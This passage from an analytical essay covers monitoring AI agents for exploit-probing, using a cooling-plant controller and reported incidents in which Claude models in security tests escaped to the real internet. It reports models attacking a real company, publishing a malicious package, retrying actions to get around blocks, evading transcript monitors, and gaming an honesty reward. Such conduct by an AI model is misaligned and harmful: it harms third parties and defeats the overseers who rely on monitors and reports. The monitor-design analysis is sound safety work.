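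This is an awkward case for a probing flag, because such a system explores where its model is weakest, and an agent looking for an exploit has reason to look in the same places. The monitor would need to know which experiments the verifier had requested, so that it could ignore those and count the rest. The verifier can only request data about uncertainties it can represent, so it would never request a test of the sensor cable in the cooling plant. The monitor would therefore count a test of the cable, unless the agent included it in a test the verifier had requested.

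### When probing was the assigned task

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The testers told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet connected. The testers therefore didn't know about a real route out of the environment, much as a world model can omit a real physical effect.

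Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first cases in July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. In its fuller assessment that September, Anthropic described four incidents involving seven runs. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents and no others as serious. The first scan had therefore picked out about 1.3 million transcripts for each run involved in an incident. No operator could respond to that many live alarms, although a machine can review them afterward.

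A flag for probing alone could not have separated these runs from ordinary ones, because every run of such an exercise consists of probing. Anthropic later applied its cybersecurity classifiers to three of the incidents. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many before the model had reached the internet. The classifiers would have stopped the attacks, but presumably the normal exercises too. Anthropic leaves them off during these tests because they flag so much.

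The auto-mode classifier would have blocked 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5, 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, and only 7% of those by an unreleased research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like a regular exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow. Making an exception for legitimate probing may therefore have let a real attack through.

The targets of the probing would have been much more informative. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about action 30, and at about action 1,400 it published a malicious software package that real machines then installed. An alarm for any contact with an address outside the exercise could have stopped it more than 1,300 actions before it published the package. Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking its intended target before it found a real company with nearly the same name. About 25 actions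 later, it was downloading users' email addresses. The same alarm would have given much less warning in that run, but still enough for an automatic block.

Engineers can list the addresses that belong to an exercise, so this alarm can work without anyone determining why a model is probing. They could write a similar list of permitted fan speeds and switching patterns for a cooling plant, but this would be harder because they may not know which details of a command matter physically.

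Since the incidents, Anthropic has deployed a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to a working probing flag, though it guards a software boundary that its designers know about. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents.

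An earlier type of monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, did less well. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing the real internet as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the commands and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. For the research model, though, the monitor needed the reasoning and flagged nothing from the commands and results alone. A monitor may need to assess an agent's actions twice, once without the agent's reasoning and once with it.

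### Declared plans and budgets

Most harmless probing could stop raising alarms if the people or agents responsible declared it in advance. A plan for the cooling plant might allow the controller to vary fan 12 between 60% and 80% of full speed for up to an hour on Tuesday night, using only its normal switching pattern, to check whether the filter is clogged. The monitor would compare the commands with the plan and raise an alarm for unexplained probing outside it.

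This could greatly improve the figures in the last row of the table. If the engineers and the controller declared 99% of their tuning, the undeclared 1% would cause a false alarm about every ten days, which is also how often a real search occurs. About half of the alarms would be real, and an operator could investigate every one.

The budget in the plan limits how much an agent can learn even if it has a hidden purpose. At 100 unexplained variations a week, the 900-trial search for a shift of 0.01 degrees would take nine weeks. But finding a two-degree shift takes only one trial, so a budget would do little to stop an agent from finding the largest effects. An agent could also hide a test inside an approved plan, for example by changing the switching pattern while it varied the fan speed. To prevent that, the plan has to fix every part of the command that the controller is not supposed to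 vary. Equipment could enforce some of these limits. Drivers written for the Model Hardware Standard, for instance, produce a file for the agent that lists the safety limits that will be enforced.

People also seem to examine plans more carefully than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. Users may reject a plan just because they would prefer another approach, so this doesn't prove that they are better at finding dangers in plans. The drawback of requiring plans is that somebody has to review them, and the controller has to wait when it needs to respond to something unexpected.

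### Asking a person first

The operators could instead require approval before each unusual measurement. If each decision took 30 seconds, reviewing 10,000 alarms a day would take 83 hours, which is more than ten people could do in eight-hour shifts. Reviewing ten alarms a day would take five minutes.

Even if there were enough reviewers, they might miss the important request. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one of their approval prompts with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a real plant. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its own product.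 But the decline over a session is what we would expect from Axelsson's argument, and approval probably works best if operators receive few requests.

### Blocking, pausing and handing over

Even a fairly inaccurate alarm can be worthwhile if false alarms have only minor consequences. A false-alarm rate of up to 1% was acceptable for ANVIL, the RowHammer defence, because a false alarm only made it refresh a few memory rows. For a cooling plant, suppose that an hour on the backup controller costs £20 in extra electricity and that stopping a real search prevents £1 million of damage. Switching to the backup for an hour is then worth the cost if the alarm has more than a one-in-50,000 chance of being real. The command-by-command flag is below that threshold, with 111,000 false alarms for each true one. The shift-by-shift count is well above it, even with ten false alarms a day.

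Blocking a single command usually disrupts the work even less. When auto mode blocks an action, it gives Claude the reason and lets it try something safer, and it stops for human help only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every false alarm ended the session instead, a 0.4% false-alarm rate would leave only about a 2% chance of completing 1,000 actions. However, each block also gives the agent information about the alarm. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from blocked actions in a few experiments, the model often tried similar actions to get around the block. The classifier blocked these simple variations too, but a more capable agent might find one that worked.

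Pausing gives people time to investigate, but it can be disruptive. After the incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and kept some paused longer pending review. A cooling plant cannot stop cooling for several weeks, but the controller could keep its current settings for a few minutes while an engineer looks at the log. Holding a fan's setting constant also stops the controller from learning more about that fan by varying it. However, the settings may become unsuitable if the servers suddenly get busier.

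For a longer investigation, the plant has to switch to its backup controller. The backup uses more power and may be unable to handle an aisle that is already hot, or unusual conditions that the main controller has learned to manage. Somebody also has to decide whether to switch back, which may be difficult if the log shows an unusual test but not its purpose.

Operators can wait for further alarms before responding fully. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring all of them makes the detector useless, and it analyzes policies based on a waiting time. At the cooling plant, a first alarm might only trigger more detailed logging, a second might freeze the fan's switching pattern, and a third might bring in the backup. Most false alarms would then cause little disruption, but a fast search would have more time to finish.

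### Training against the flag

Developers might also want to penalize a controller during training whenever it raises the flag. This could run into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training partly because a model was gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

A controller can avoid the penalty by giving up its searches or by making them harder to detect. Suppose developers start with 1,000 candidate controllers, of which 90 search openly for exploits, ten search covertly, and the rest don't search. The flag catches 90% of the open searchers and 10% of the covert ones, so in the first round it catches 82 of the 100 searchers. The developers discard those, which leaves nine open and nine covert searchers. The flag catches only half of these 18 in a second round,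 and about 18% of the remaining nine in a third.

The selection removed 91 of the 100 searchers in two rounds, but the flag became much worse at detecting the survivors, and the developers could easily take a lack of flags to mean that the remaining models were safe. Gradient-based training could make this worse, because it can create new ways to avoid detection as well as select among existing ones. To avoid rewarding models for evading its probing classifier, Anthropic modified the version it uses in training. Developers could also keep a second, different flag that they never use for training or for choosing between models, and check whether the two still agree.

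Another problem with penalizing all information-gathering is that careful agents need information. Suppose a controller can save £10 by trusting a working sensor, but the sensor has a 5% chance of being faulty, and trusting a faulty one would cost £100. Trusting it without testing is worth 0.95 × £10 − 0.05 × £100, or £4.50 on average. With a free, decisive test first, the average rises to 0.95 × £10, or £9.50. A training penalty equivalent to £6 per test would reduce this to £3.50. The controller would then do better to skip the test, and it would trust a faulty sensor one time in 20.

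In the Anthropic incidents, the research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real, though it misread the results and attacked anyway. Mythos 5 never tested this systematically. A flag for experiments unrelated to the task might therefore have singled out the model that was trying harder to understand its situation. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with a banner saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model acted against the company fell from about 69% to 23%. With an explicit instruction from the operator, the share fell to zero, so an answer would probably have stopped the model if it had asked.

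Anthropic trained the released version of Mythos 5 with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. It also removed some training environments that taught the model to respect boundaries, which it now considers a mistake. Because the two changes were made together, nobody can tell whether, or how much, the penalty contributed to the model's recklessness.

Developers could reduce the risk by exempting questions to operators, document searches and declared tests from any penalty. A controller that was unsure about a sensor could then use these to find out, and it would be penalized only for undeclared physical experiments. The exemption for document searches has a drawback, because maintenance records can also reveal an exploit.
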